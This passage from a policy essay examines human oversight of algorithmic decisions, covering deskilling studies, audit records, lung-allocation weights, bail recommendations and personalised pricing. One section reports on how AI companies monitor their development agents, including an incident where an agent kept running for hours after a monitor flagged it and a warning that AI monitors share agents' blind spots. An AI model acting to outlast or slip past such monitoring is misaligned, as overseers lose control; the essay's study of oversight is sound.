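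A person can still be useful despite this. Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that a human in the loop might do, only some of which involve correcting mistakes. A person might also explain a decision, treat someone with dignity or slow the process down. A judge who never improves on the algorithm could still be worth having if she listens to the defendant and gives him reasons. Lawmakers need to say which job they want done, because the jobs can conflict. For example, a reviewer whose job is to slow things down will do it badly if her manager counts how many cases she clears.

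Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase fits robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. Most decision systems have no such return path, so the phrase can suggest control that doesn't exist. Wilson and colleagues compare using it for reassurance to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how green it is. They suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. Their paper is a short polemic with no new measurements, but the question is good. An agency could answer it by leaving the reviewer out of a random sample of low-stakes cases and comparing the results with those of reviewed cases.

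### Justifying the system beforehand

Green would have an agency justify an algorithm before using it, instead of relying on a reviewer to catch its mistakes afterwards. In the first of two stages, the agency explains in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on judging individual circumstances and how well the algorithm has performed in open, rigorous tests.

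| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide |

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency has to show that they can do so effectively. It would run experiments with ordinary people, then with the professionals who would use the system, and keep monitoring their decisions after launch. In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, which the public or an elected body must approve. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have similarly needed the council's permission before using surveillance technology.

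This plan deals with responsibility better than a reviewer's signature does, because senior officials have to defend the system before anything goes wrong. It also allows a preference-only system in some cases. Closing an icy road probably belongs in the bottom left of the table, and sentencing on the right.

But people will disagree about how much discretion a decision needs, which is often the whole dispute. Approval also takes time, and if an algorithm would prevent deaths, people may die while officials prepare their case. Software also changes often, so a council would have to decide which updates need a new vote.

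### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher asked whether government by algorithm could be legitimate even if it produced good results. On his view, the legitimacy of public decisions depends partly on whether the people they bind can take part in making them and understand the reasons for them. As algorithms improve, officials have more reason to defer to them, and it becomes harder for anyone to follow or dispute what the government is doing. Danaher considered several remedies, including human review, and doubted that they would fully solve the problem.

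Defenders of preference-only systems can say that the public takes part by setting the goals. Voters can't follow most of an epidemiologist's calculations either, and few people think that makes vaccination policy illegitimate. This is a good reply as long as someone can question the algorithm's results, as other scientists question the epidemiologist's, and voters can remove the officials who rely on the algorithm.

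The case for a preference-only system is weaker if the public chooses goals from a list that someone else wrote. Ji argues that an AI system's authority often begins before any final decision, when "need" becomes a predicted cost or "merit" becomes a score. A strict preference-only system would therefore have to let residents reject the measure as well as fill in a number, which would make it less strict.

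### Do people lose the ability to judge?

The city still needs someone who can tell when its formula has gone wrong. Engineers may learn to do that by assessing bends themselves, so a system that did all the assessing could leave nobody able to supervise it.

The best-known evidence of such a loss of skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before AI became part of routine care, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI. But the study wasn't randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports objections that the patients in the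 two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per examination also didn't clearly fall, as it should have if the doctors had lost skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth) at least 5 millimetres wide.

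| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Almost all of the less experienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible.

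The Norwegian result is reassuring but limited. AI hadn't helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The study also had no comparison group that never used AI.

Experiments on simpler tasks have found more harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some people an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems, then took it away for three more. In the larger of two such experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, and the others solved 77%. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These people solved 65%, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

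The experiment took about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for a correct answer. People with AI had also practised less, so the gap may be due more to missed practice or less effort than to the loss of an existing skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, with 3,132 participants, that also suggest effort matters. People with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the advice was nearly always wrong. The researchers concluded that people could still use their own judgement when motivated. They didn't test advice that was usually right, which is the more common situation.

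If practice and effort are the main problem, the city could have its engineers assess a random sample of bends before they see the software's recommendations. This would keep them in practice, and their answers would help test the software.

### What people say they want

Most people in the *Worse Than Human?* survey chose an algorithm when it was cheaper than a human, which suggests that many would give up a human decision for a modest benefit. The survey collected 3,971 usable responses from online workers about a gift card, a traffic fine, a bank loan and a place in a clinical trial. When people didn't know either decision maker's error rate and everything else was equal, 65% preferred the human. Bambauer and Risch left out criminal sentencing, where they thought deeper moral commitments might matter more.

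Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels studied moral choices in experiments that the business school Chicago Booth summarises. They told 700 people that a health insurer was considering using an algorithm for certain decisions. The more morally relevant people thought a decision was, the more likely they were to say they would change insurers. A further study suggested that people object because they expect an algorithm to consider only outcomes, but expect a person to consider fairness and honesty too. People also disliked human decision makers who simply weighed costs against benefits, but still trusted these people more than algorithms. Part of the objection is therefore to how the decision is made, and an algorithm that followed moral rules might bother people less.

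These attitudes matter to a government that wants people to accept its decisions, but they don't settle what it owes them. Most people might be happy for an algorithm to sentence defendants because they never expect to be defendants. If Loomis had a right to understand his sentence, a majority couldn't give it up for him. People can also make the opposite mistake and insist on a human judge who treats them worse than an algorithm would. Survey participants also tended to stick with whichever decision maker they were first assigned, so their answers partly reflect how the researchers set up the question.

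Governments could let each person choose between a human and an algorithm. In one version of the survey's traffic scenario, a driver who lost the case would pay $200 if the algorithm decided and $300 if a human did. But if a real court charged those amounts, mostly drivers who could afford to risk another $100 would choose the human.

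## What should be recorded about the human inputs that remain?

Even a strict preference-only system depends on people, who choose its goal, prices and decision threshold. An organisation that uses one should record those choices in enough detail for someone else to rerun its decisions. If people can override the system, the organisation should record what they did, their reasons and what happened next. Their reasons aren't enough on their own because people often don't know why they decided something. An independent auditor needs to see the full record, though not all of it has to be public.

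### Two algorithms

Someone who suspects a company of discrimination has to find out why it hired the people it did, and the managers may lie about their reasons or not know them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to prove, provided the law requires companies to keep the right records.

They point out that such a system usually contains two algorithms. A "screener" scores each applicant, and a "trainer" builds the screener from data on past cases. The people who set up the trainer make the important choices:

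- the outcome to predict, such as a salesperson's sales in her first year
- the candidate predictors, which are the facts that the screener may use
- the training sample, which is the set of past cases that the trainer learns from

The trainer then uses the data to select predictors and set their weights. If left-handed police officers have done as well as right-handed ones, handedness will get no weight. But if the designers chose arrests as the outcome, the trainer will favour applicants who are likely to make many arrests over those who would get on well with the community. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore think investigators should concentrate on the human choices. Reading the code wouldn't help investigators much, since there is no general way to tell what a program will do without running it, so they need a working copy and the data.

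### Tracing a gap to a choice

Suppose a company's screener gives men an average of 12 points more than women. Kleinberg and colleagues show that such a gap always splits into four parts:

gap in scores = gap in true performance + effect of the outcome + effect of the predictors + effect of the training

| What the company compares | Men's average minus women's | Change |
|---|---|---|
| True performance in the job | 2 | |
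| First-year sales, the chosen outcome | 7 | +5 |
| Best possible forecast of those sales from the application form | 9 | +2 |
| Actual score, from a screener trained on past staff | 12 | +3 |

In this example, the choice of outcome widens the gap the most. A choice can also narrow the gap, so two biased choices may partly cancel out. The 2 points in the top row may also have an unfair cause, such as worse schooling, but the company's algorithm didn't create that difference.

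Nobody can observe true performance directly, so an investigator changes one choice at a time and retrains the screener. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an estate agency whose algorithm predicts first-year sales and disadvantages women. If predicting sales over two years would remove the disadvantage and barely affect the agency's total sales, the agency would find it hard to defend its choice of first-year sales.

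To test the predictors, the investigator can add facts that the company left out. A company might record which high school each applicant attended but not their grades, so that good students from poor schools can't stand out. Removing a fact to prevent discrimination can also harm the people it was meant to protect. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions using data on American students. In simulated classes where 14% of students got low college grades, Black students made up 7% of the class if the algorithm didn't use race and 19% if it did. High-school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, and the algorithm could allow for this only if its data included race. The law may still forbid using race in this way, but the result is a good reason to record what the designers left out.

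The training sample can also mislead because of whom it leaves out. Suppose a manager feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interview badly. An algorithm trained on the people he hired will underrate female applicants, because the data don't show how the stronger ones would have performed. An investigator should therefore compare the training sample with everyone who applied. She can also train her own screener from the same materials. If hers is much more accurate, the company was either careless or hiding something.

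Another test is to change one fact about a person and run the screener again. If it rejects an applicant but would accept her with a high-school diploma, lacking a diploma led to the rejection. No manager could explain a rejection as reliably. But the test can miss indirect discrimination. Changing "female" to "male" has no effect on a screener that never sees the applicant's sex, even if it penalises people who went to a women's college.

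### Why people's reasons aren't enough

If an organisation asks people to explain their choices, their explanations may be sincere and still wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

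Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by looking for a plausible cause, not by observing their own thinking. In another of their experiments, they left a passage out of a story for some readers. The passage did not detectably change the story's emotional impact, but 86% of the people who read it said it had increased the impact. People who read the story without the passage predicted much the same effect, so both groups were probably relying on common beliefs about what makes a story moving.

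In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a patient with epilepsy. To treat it, surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the patient's brain. The left half, which controls speech, saw a picture of a bird's foot, and the right half saw a snowstorm. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. The left half had no access to the real reason, but when Gazzaniga asked why, the patient immediately said the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* describes another case, in which researchers showed the word for "stand up" to the right half of such a patient's brain. He stood and said he had needed to stretch. These cases show that a person can confidently explain an action without knowing its cause, but they don't show that people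 with intact brains often do.

Researchers have also run experiments in which they secretly swap people's choices. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* recounts the first of these, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice while looking at the other one. They noticed the swap in only 13% of trials. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey about moral questions. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. A city that wants to know how a resident answered its survey should therefore keep her original answer, since she might defend a wrong copy of it.

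Other research suggests that people understand their own choices better than this. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared how much weight people said they gave to each feature of an option with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies, and between a third and a half of participants correctly named the method they had used. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports that such correlations usually ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 in earlier research. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also have weaknesses, because the researchers deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of making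 it. On that view, a shopper could accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed better.

The organisation should therefore record people's stated reasons, but treat them as claims to test. People should write down their reasons before anyone knows the outcome, and the organisation should store them with the information each person had and the decision they made. If an engineer says she rejects barriers on bends where drivers can see far ahead, an auditor can then check whether she rejects them more often on those bends.

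### What to store and who should see it

Different readers need different parts of the record. The public should be able to tell what the system is meant to do, and anyone affected by a decision should be able to dispute it. An auditor has to rerun the system, which often requires data that would be unfair or unsafe to publish.

| Input | What to store | Who should see it | What a reader can test |
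|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Exact wording, rejected alternatives, who approved it | Everyone | Whether later actions fit the goal |
| Proxy | Exact measure and the reason for choosing it | Everyone; the auditor also gets the data | Who gains or loses under another measure |
| Weights | Formula, and results under the alternatives | Everyone | Whether different weights change the decision |
| Willingness to pay | Questions, original answers, any corrections | Public: questions and range of answers. Auditor: individual answers without names | Whether the wording changed the answers |
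| Decision threshold | Value, and the assumed harm of each kind of mistake | Everyone; affected people also see how close they were | How many decisions change at another threshold |
| Training labels | Who made them, under what instructions, and which cases are missing | Public: a summary. Auditor: everything | Whether other people would label the cases the same way |
| Instructions to an AI model | Full text, earlier versions, exact model and settings | Public: any part that sets policy. Auditor: everything | What changes without a particular instruction |
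| Overrides | Recommendation, final decision, reason, information available, time taken, outcome | Public: totals. Affected people: their own case. Auditor: everything | Whether overrides improve decisions |

Recording the goal with a date makes it harder to invent a justification later. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a company that has to explain why its algorithm predicts punctuality. If the company says it values punctuality most, a court can check whether years of its performance reviews and promotions fit that claim.

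The proxy is often the most useful thing to tell the person affected. Telling a patient in one sentence that the hospital algorithm's score predicted the cost of her care would have helped her more than showing her thousands of lines of code.

The record should include the weights that were rejected, because they show what the organisation gave up. Suppose one hiring formula would choose workers who are 1% more productive but cut the number of minority hires by 10%. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the algorithm can calculate this trade-off but can't determine whether it is acceptable. Whoever decides that should sign the record. Corrections to a survey should be recorded and signed in the same way. If the city reduces residents' stated willingness to pay by a fifth because people tend to exaggerate, an official has changed the price, and the record should include both the stated and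 the reduced figures.

Training labels are the recorded results that the trainer learns to predict, and many are human opinions. If managers gave women low ratings regardless of the quality of their work, an algorithm that predicts ratings will repeat the managers' bias. An auditor could ask new raters to judge a sample of the work without knowing who did it.

Written instructions need different treatment, because an agency that uses a large language model usually hasn't trained it and can't retrace its developer's choices. The agency can still record the instructions it wrote. An instruction to treat gaps in employment as a warning sign is a policy, even if it is in a text file that no senior official has read. An auditor could delete that instruction, rerun 1,000 old applications and count how many results change. She should run each application several times, since a model may give different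 answers to the same text. The agency should also keep the original outputs in case the developer withdraws that version of the model. It would have good reason to withhold some instructions from the public, such as those for detecting fraud.

The record should include the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the algorithm as well as the overrides. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a reviewer who made ten overrides considered twenty cases or two thousand.

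### A record for the road barrier

A human input record is a stored account of each human choice that shaped a decision: who made it, when, on what question and with what effect. Suppose the city lets its traffic engineer override the software, and she rejects the barrier. The record might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer road deaths, at a cost residents would accept | City council, 12 January |
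| Proxy | Deaths within 30 days of a crash, from police reports | Road safety department, 20 January |
| Weights | Every death counts equally; injuries count for nothing | City council, 12 January |
| Willingness to pay | $80 a year to cut yearly risk by 1 in 100,000; average of 1,200 answers, uncorrected | Residents, 1–28 February |
| Population | 100,000 | City statistician, 1 March |
| Threshold | Build if the yearly benefit is greater than the yearly cost | City council, 12 January |
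| Training labels | Police officers' descriptions of crashes on 620 bends over 15 years | Data team chose the sample, 2 April |
| Instruction to the AI model that reads the reports | Count only crashes in which a vehicle left the road | Data team, 10 April |
| Cost | $300,000 a year | Road safety department, 20 April |
| Forecast | 0.05 deaths prevented a year; plausible range 0.02 to 0.08 | Software, 4 May |
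| Recommendation | Build | Software, 4 May |
| Override | Don't build | Traffic engineer, 11 May |
| Information behind the override | Site visit; the city will resurface the bend in June, which the software didn't know | Traffic engineer, 11 May |
| Effect of the override | Forecast falls to 0.03 deaths prevented a year, because the new surface will prevent some of the same crashes | Traffic engineer, 11 May |
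| Outcome | Crashes on the bend, due after one year and again after three | Auditor |

Anyone can recompute the decision:

1. Value of one death avoided: 100,000 × $80 = $8,000,000
2. Surplus on the software's forecast: 0.05 × $8,000,000 − $300,000 = $100,000, so build
3. Surplus on the engineer's forecast: 0.03 × $8,000,000 − $300,000 = −$60,000, so don't build

The engineer disputes the software's forecast, which is a question of fact, and she has not changed the residents' price. Her own forecast doesn't have to be exactly right, because any forecast below 0.0375 supports her decision. If she had written that $80 was too much to spend on safety, she would have been replacing the residents' preference with her own, and the council could have reversed her decision for that reason.

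A reader might also question the council's choices, such as giving injuries no value. Even under the engineer's forecast, the barrier would be worth building if it prevented injuries valued at more than $60,000 a year. Checking the forecast is harder because it requires the model and the police reports, so the auditor should do it.

### Scoring a year of overrides

Because deaths are rare, the city can score the engineer's overrides by counting all crashes in which a vehicle leaves the road. Suppose she rejects 20 of the software's recommended barriers in one year. The software had forecast that, without the barriers, those bends would have 60 such crashes the following year. She had forecast 36, and there were 40.

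Her forecast was off by 4 and the software's by 20. If crashes happen independently and 60 was the right average, the chance of 40 or fewer would be less than 1%. The auditor should then look at bends where the engineer and the software both decided against a barrier. If the software's forecasts were equally bad there, the software may have a general fault that the city could fix without her. If they were accurate, she probably knew something about the 20 bends that the software didn't take into account.

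It is less certain that her overrides saved money. Suppose all 20 bends have the same costs and benefits as the original one, and the benefit of a barrier is proportional to the number of crashes. The barriers would then break even at 45 crashes a year. The actual count of 40 is evidence for the engineer's decisions, but if the true average were 45, the city would still see 40 or fewer crashes in about a quarter of years. The city would need several years of records to be confident.

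The records also can't show what would have happened if the city had built the barriers. To find out, the city could build them on a few of the rejected bends, chosen at random. This would be easier to justify for bends where the engineer was unsure.

### Which decisions AI companies keep for people

AI companies face a larger version of the same problem, because their agents now do much of the work of AI development. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the results. The share was less than 1% in February. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues proposed a standard for disclosing how much of this work companies have handed to agents. They want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop it.

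Each company would list the major decisions it reserves for people, such as approving a large training run, deploying a model internally or shutting down agents. It would also describe any case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Such a list would be new information. Anthropic, for instance, has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

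For other work, the company would rate from 0 to 5 how independently agents perform each kind of task, and state how much computing power agents can use for experiments without permission. It would separately flag any line of research in which agents lead every task, because a company-wide average could hide it.

A list of reserved decisions is of little use if people approve whatever the agents suggest. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore have companies plant flawed proposals among the agents' real ones and report how many of them people reject. US airports run a similar test by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto security screeners' X-ray displays. Such tests provide much better evidence than asking reviewers whether they think for themselves. But reviewers who suspect a test may be unusually careful, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. Companies should also report how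 many sound proposals people reject, because someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The speed of oversight also matters. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report each of these delays.

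Companies could give this information to the government in confidence, publish it, or do some of each. Pistillo and colleagues also want outsiders to check it, partly because most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive independent assessment so far is redacted. Their proposed measures leave out the written goals that people give the agents. An auditor would need those goals to judge whether an agent had pursued them.

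### Cost, secrecy and unread records

Keeping records costs money, especially for systems such as web search, whose algorithms constantly learn from new data. Companies may not store enough to reconstruct how such a system worked at a particular moment. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that compliance could be expensive but expect companies could automate much of the storage. They note that after the 2008 financial crisis, US law required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract.

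Staff time may cost more than storage. If a clerk approves 400 recommendations a day, writing about each one for five minutes would take more than 33 hours. The software should record routine approvals automatically, and the clerk should explain only her overrides and a small random sample of approvals.

Companies will also object that records reveal trade secrets, as Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity* notes. A government agency often depends on an outside supplier that doesn't want to publish how its product works and can charge high prices for updates. Showing the details only to an auditor who must keep them confidential would meet much of this objection. The supplier has a weak claim to secrecy over a goal, price or threshold that the public or its officials chose. Its choice of predictors may be commercially valuable, but a city can make access for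 auditors a condition of signing the contract, when it still has some bargaining power.

The objection that nobody will read the records is harder to answer. People at Anthropic review only a tiny share of the records that its monitors flag, and a city's auditor might not review a much larger share. Software could do some checks without a reader, such as recomputing every road decision overnight and reporting any that don't match the record. AI could look for less obvious problems, although Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

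An auditor could also read 50 randomly chosen records a month. If 5% of all records had a serious problem, she would have a 92% chance of finding at least one in a month. If only one record in a thousand did, her chance would be about 5%. To find rare problems, the city would have to rely mainly on automatic checks and complaints, which is another reason to show people the records of their own cases.

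## How does disclosure change what people say and do?

People often change their answers and decisions when they know others will see them. Officials who must explain their overrides may stop making careless ones, but also good ones that would be hard to defend if they went wrong. Buyers have a reason to understate their willingness to pay if the seller will see it. A reasonable rule is to publish the choices of people who exercise power over others, but only the totals of private individuals' preferences. The American system for allocating donated lungs shows the benefits of this rule and some of its difficulties.

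### How lungs got published weights

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which American patients receive offers of donated organs. It used to sort lung patients into 36 classes, based partly on whether they were within 250 nautical miles of the donor. A patient 251 miles away could therefore lose a lung to a much less urgent patient 249 miles away. Since 2023, the network has instead given each patient a score out of 100, and it publishes the weight of each factor in the score.

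To help choose the weights, the network asked people to compare pairs of criteria, such as medical urgency and access for children. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part and typically spent eight minutes on the comparisons. About 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. Researchers also estimated the weights implied by the old rules.

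| Share of the score (%) | Old rules, estimated | Public comparisons | From 2023 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 5 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 4 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having once donated an organ | not counted | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
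| Closeness to the donor | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The 81% figure is somewhat misleading because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. But distance was still the most important factor over more realistic ranges, even though participants in the exercise ranked it last.

Miller and Alcorn explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021) that the network's lung committee had ten sets of weights simulated to see how many patients would die waiting and how far lungs would travel. The committee then gave the two survival criteria half the score, more than the 37% they received in the public exercise.

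Alcorn published the results by group. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, gave more weight to short distances than any other group. Short distances make their work easier, so readers can take that interest into account without knowing how any individual answered.

### A change of five points

Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the computer multiplies that rating by the criterion's weight. Suppose one patient is sicker and another is closer to the donor.

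| | Sicker patient | Closer patient |
|---|---|---|
| Points for everything except closeness, 2023 weights | 40 | 36 |
| Rating for closeness | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total with closeness at 10% | 42 | 41 |
| Total with closeness at 15% | 40.8 | 41.5 |

The sicker patient gets the first offer under the 2023 weights, and the closer patient gets it under the 2026 weights. (The real change also replaced the formula for rating distance.)

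The network's board approved the increase to 15% as an emergency measure in November 2025, by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN (2025). The board hoped shorter distances would reduce departures from the ranking. The lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system then, partly because such departures were already falling. If the board insisted on a change, the committee thought 15% was the most responsible choice because its modelling linked higher percentages to more deaths on the waiting list, although short patients looked vulnerable even at 15%.

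The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups objected that the board had acted without communicating clearly with the public or engaging patients. The board had promised a public comment period, but allowed it to start up to six months after the change took effect. Patients could see from the published weights exactly what they had lost, but too late to influence the vote.

Public comments can also be less independent than they look. Several comments on the *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* page run by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, share whole paragraphs. Their arguments may still be right, but counting them would measure opinion poorly.

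### Recording why a patient was skipped

Organ procurement organisations skipped patients at the top of the ranking in 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times as often as a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The figure for June 2025 was 15.2% of allocations, though the two figures may be defined differently.

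In February 2025 the US health secretary ordered the network to plan how to bring its members into line, as OPTN (2025) records. In May, HRSA asked for a definition precise enough to count the skips, which OPTN supplied in June. The count relies on five codes that organisations use to explain why they bypassed a patient:

- an operational problem at the procurement organisation
- a medical emergency involving the donor
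- no offer because of an attempt to place the organ quickly
- not offered because of quick placement
- "other", with an explanation

Organisations must report the codes within 30 days. The network also announced in OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* that it would require a documented justification for every use of "other". Under the current guidance in HRSA's *Staying Compliant*, organisations have no approved exception for quick placement, and only transplant hospitals may redirect an organ to stop it going to waste. The federal health department, HHS (2025), launched a public dashboard of skips in August 2025. In January 2026, the government proposed a rule on procurement organisations that also raises the issue. The responsible agency, CMS (2026), expected to finalise it late in the year.

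Skipping has fallen. By November 2025 the rate for lungs was approaching its level before the new score, and in April 2026 the board heard that greater oversight had probably changed behaviour (OPTN, 2026). That seems likely, but the orders, the dashboard and the threat of discipline came within months of each other and applied to every organisation, leaving no comparison group. Board members also wondered whether the improvement would last once people felt less closely watched.

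Some of the fall could also come from a change in how skips are recorded. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition*, which used records from 2021 to 2023, found that some skips were already being missed because they were recorded under unusual codes. An organisation could improve its reported rate by using a code outside the five. The network has since defined what counts as an offer and wants electronic records of each one, which should make this harder.

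Not every skip is a mistake. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that lungs allocated out of sequence tended to be medically complex and to go to less urgent patients. A coordinator might skip ten patients whose surgeons would probably refuse a damaged lung, so that an eleventh can have it in time. HRSA counters that more organs have gone unused as skipping has increased, and that organisations that skip more also tend to waste more. But organisations that handle more damaged organs would probably both skip more patients and waste more organs, so this doesn't show that skipping fails to save organs.

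### Recommendations as a shield from blame

The coordinator can say that she followed the rules if she keeps to the ranking and the lung spoils, but she has to defend her choice if she skips ten patients and one of them dies. A change in Kentucky's bail law suggests how much this difference can matter.

Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges heard over the phone whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From that month, the state also recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation with a few spoken words, such as "flight risk".

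*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared the groups before and after the change, using about 131,000 cases. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. But the law also made judges consider the risk rating, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off.

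A judge who already knew the rating learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright attributes the recommendation's effect to reduced blame for mistakes. Suppose a judge expects 2 units of criticism if she requires money bail, and 10 if she releases someone who is then arrested. She releases people whose chance of arrest is below 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If the recommendation lets her pass half the blame for a bad release to the legislature, she expects only 5 units of criticism for it, and her threshold rises to 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

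The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Some judges may simply have thought that they should respect the legislature's wishes.

If blame explains the result, publishing overrides could discourage good ones. Suppose the city publishes the traffic engineer's name beside every barrier she rejects. If someone later dies on one of those bends, everyone can see whom to blame, but hardly anyone will notice if she approves a useless barrier. She can best protect herself by approving every barrier, even when she has good reason to think the software is wrong.

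The city can reduce this pressure by also publishing how often accepted recommendations turn out badly and naming the officials who chose the formula. An auditor should judge each override by what the engineer knew at the time. The city could publish totals promptly and wait for the auditor's review before releasing individual cases.

Publishing what people say can make them both more careful and less frank. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to release transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat reported in 2018 that less experienced members then used more data and covered more topics when discussing the economy, but took less part in the debate about what to do.

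### When a seller knows what a buyer would pay

Disclosure creates a different problem for someone who is only stating a preference. Suppose an online course costs $10 per student to run. Hana would pay up to $80 for it and Ian up to $50.

| | Hana pays | Ian pays | Seller's profit | Hana's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $50 | $50 | $50 | $80 | $30 |
| One price of $80 | $80 | doesn't buy | $70 | $0 |
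| A price for each buyer | $80 | $50 | $110 | $0 |

A seller who must charge everyone the same price for a course chooses $50. A seller who knows what each person would pay charges Hana $80 and takes the $30 she would have gained. If Hana expects this, she will say the course is worth only $50 to her, so the answers become less accurate as well as riskier to give.

Personalised prices don't hurt every buyer. If Ian would pay only $30 for the course, the best single price would be $80 and he would go without. A seller who knew his limit could offer it to him for slightly less than $30. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised prices with business customers of the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. They reported in 2023 that these prices would raise profit by 19% over the best single price, and that customers as a group would lose, although more than 60% would benefit.

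It is hard to know how common this is. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission reported that pricing consultants could use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history to set individual prices. Later that year, Consumer Reports and its partners found that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, was charging some shoppers up to 23% more than others for the same item. Instacart said these were random tests that used no personal data, and then stopped them. A shopper who sees only her own price can't tell whether it was set at random or based on her data.

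Since November 2025, New York has required many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The European Union has a similar rule for online sales. The notice gives customers a reason to look elsewhere, but it doesn't stop the seller from using their data.

An auctioneer who sees true bids poses the same danger. Even in a second-price auction, an honest bid is safe only if the auctioneer doesn't use it against the bidder later. Michael Rothkopf, Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn argued in 1990 that such auctions were rare partly because bidders feared cheating and the use of their revealed bids by suppliers or unions in later negotiations. More recently, a group of states led by Texas alleged that Google had used advertisers' past bids to raise the minimum prices it set for them. If it did, bidding honestly in one auction led to higher minimum prices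 in later ones.

### Secret ballots and public turnout

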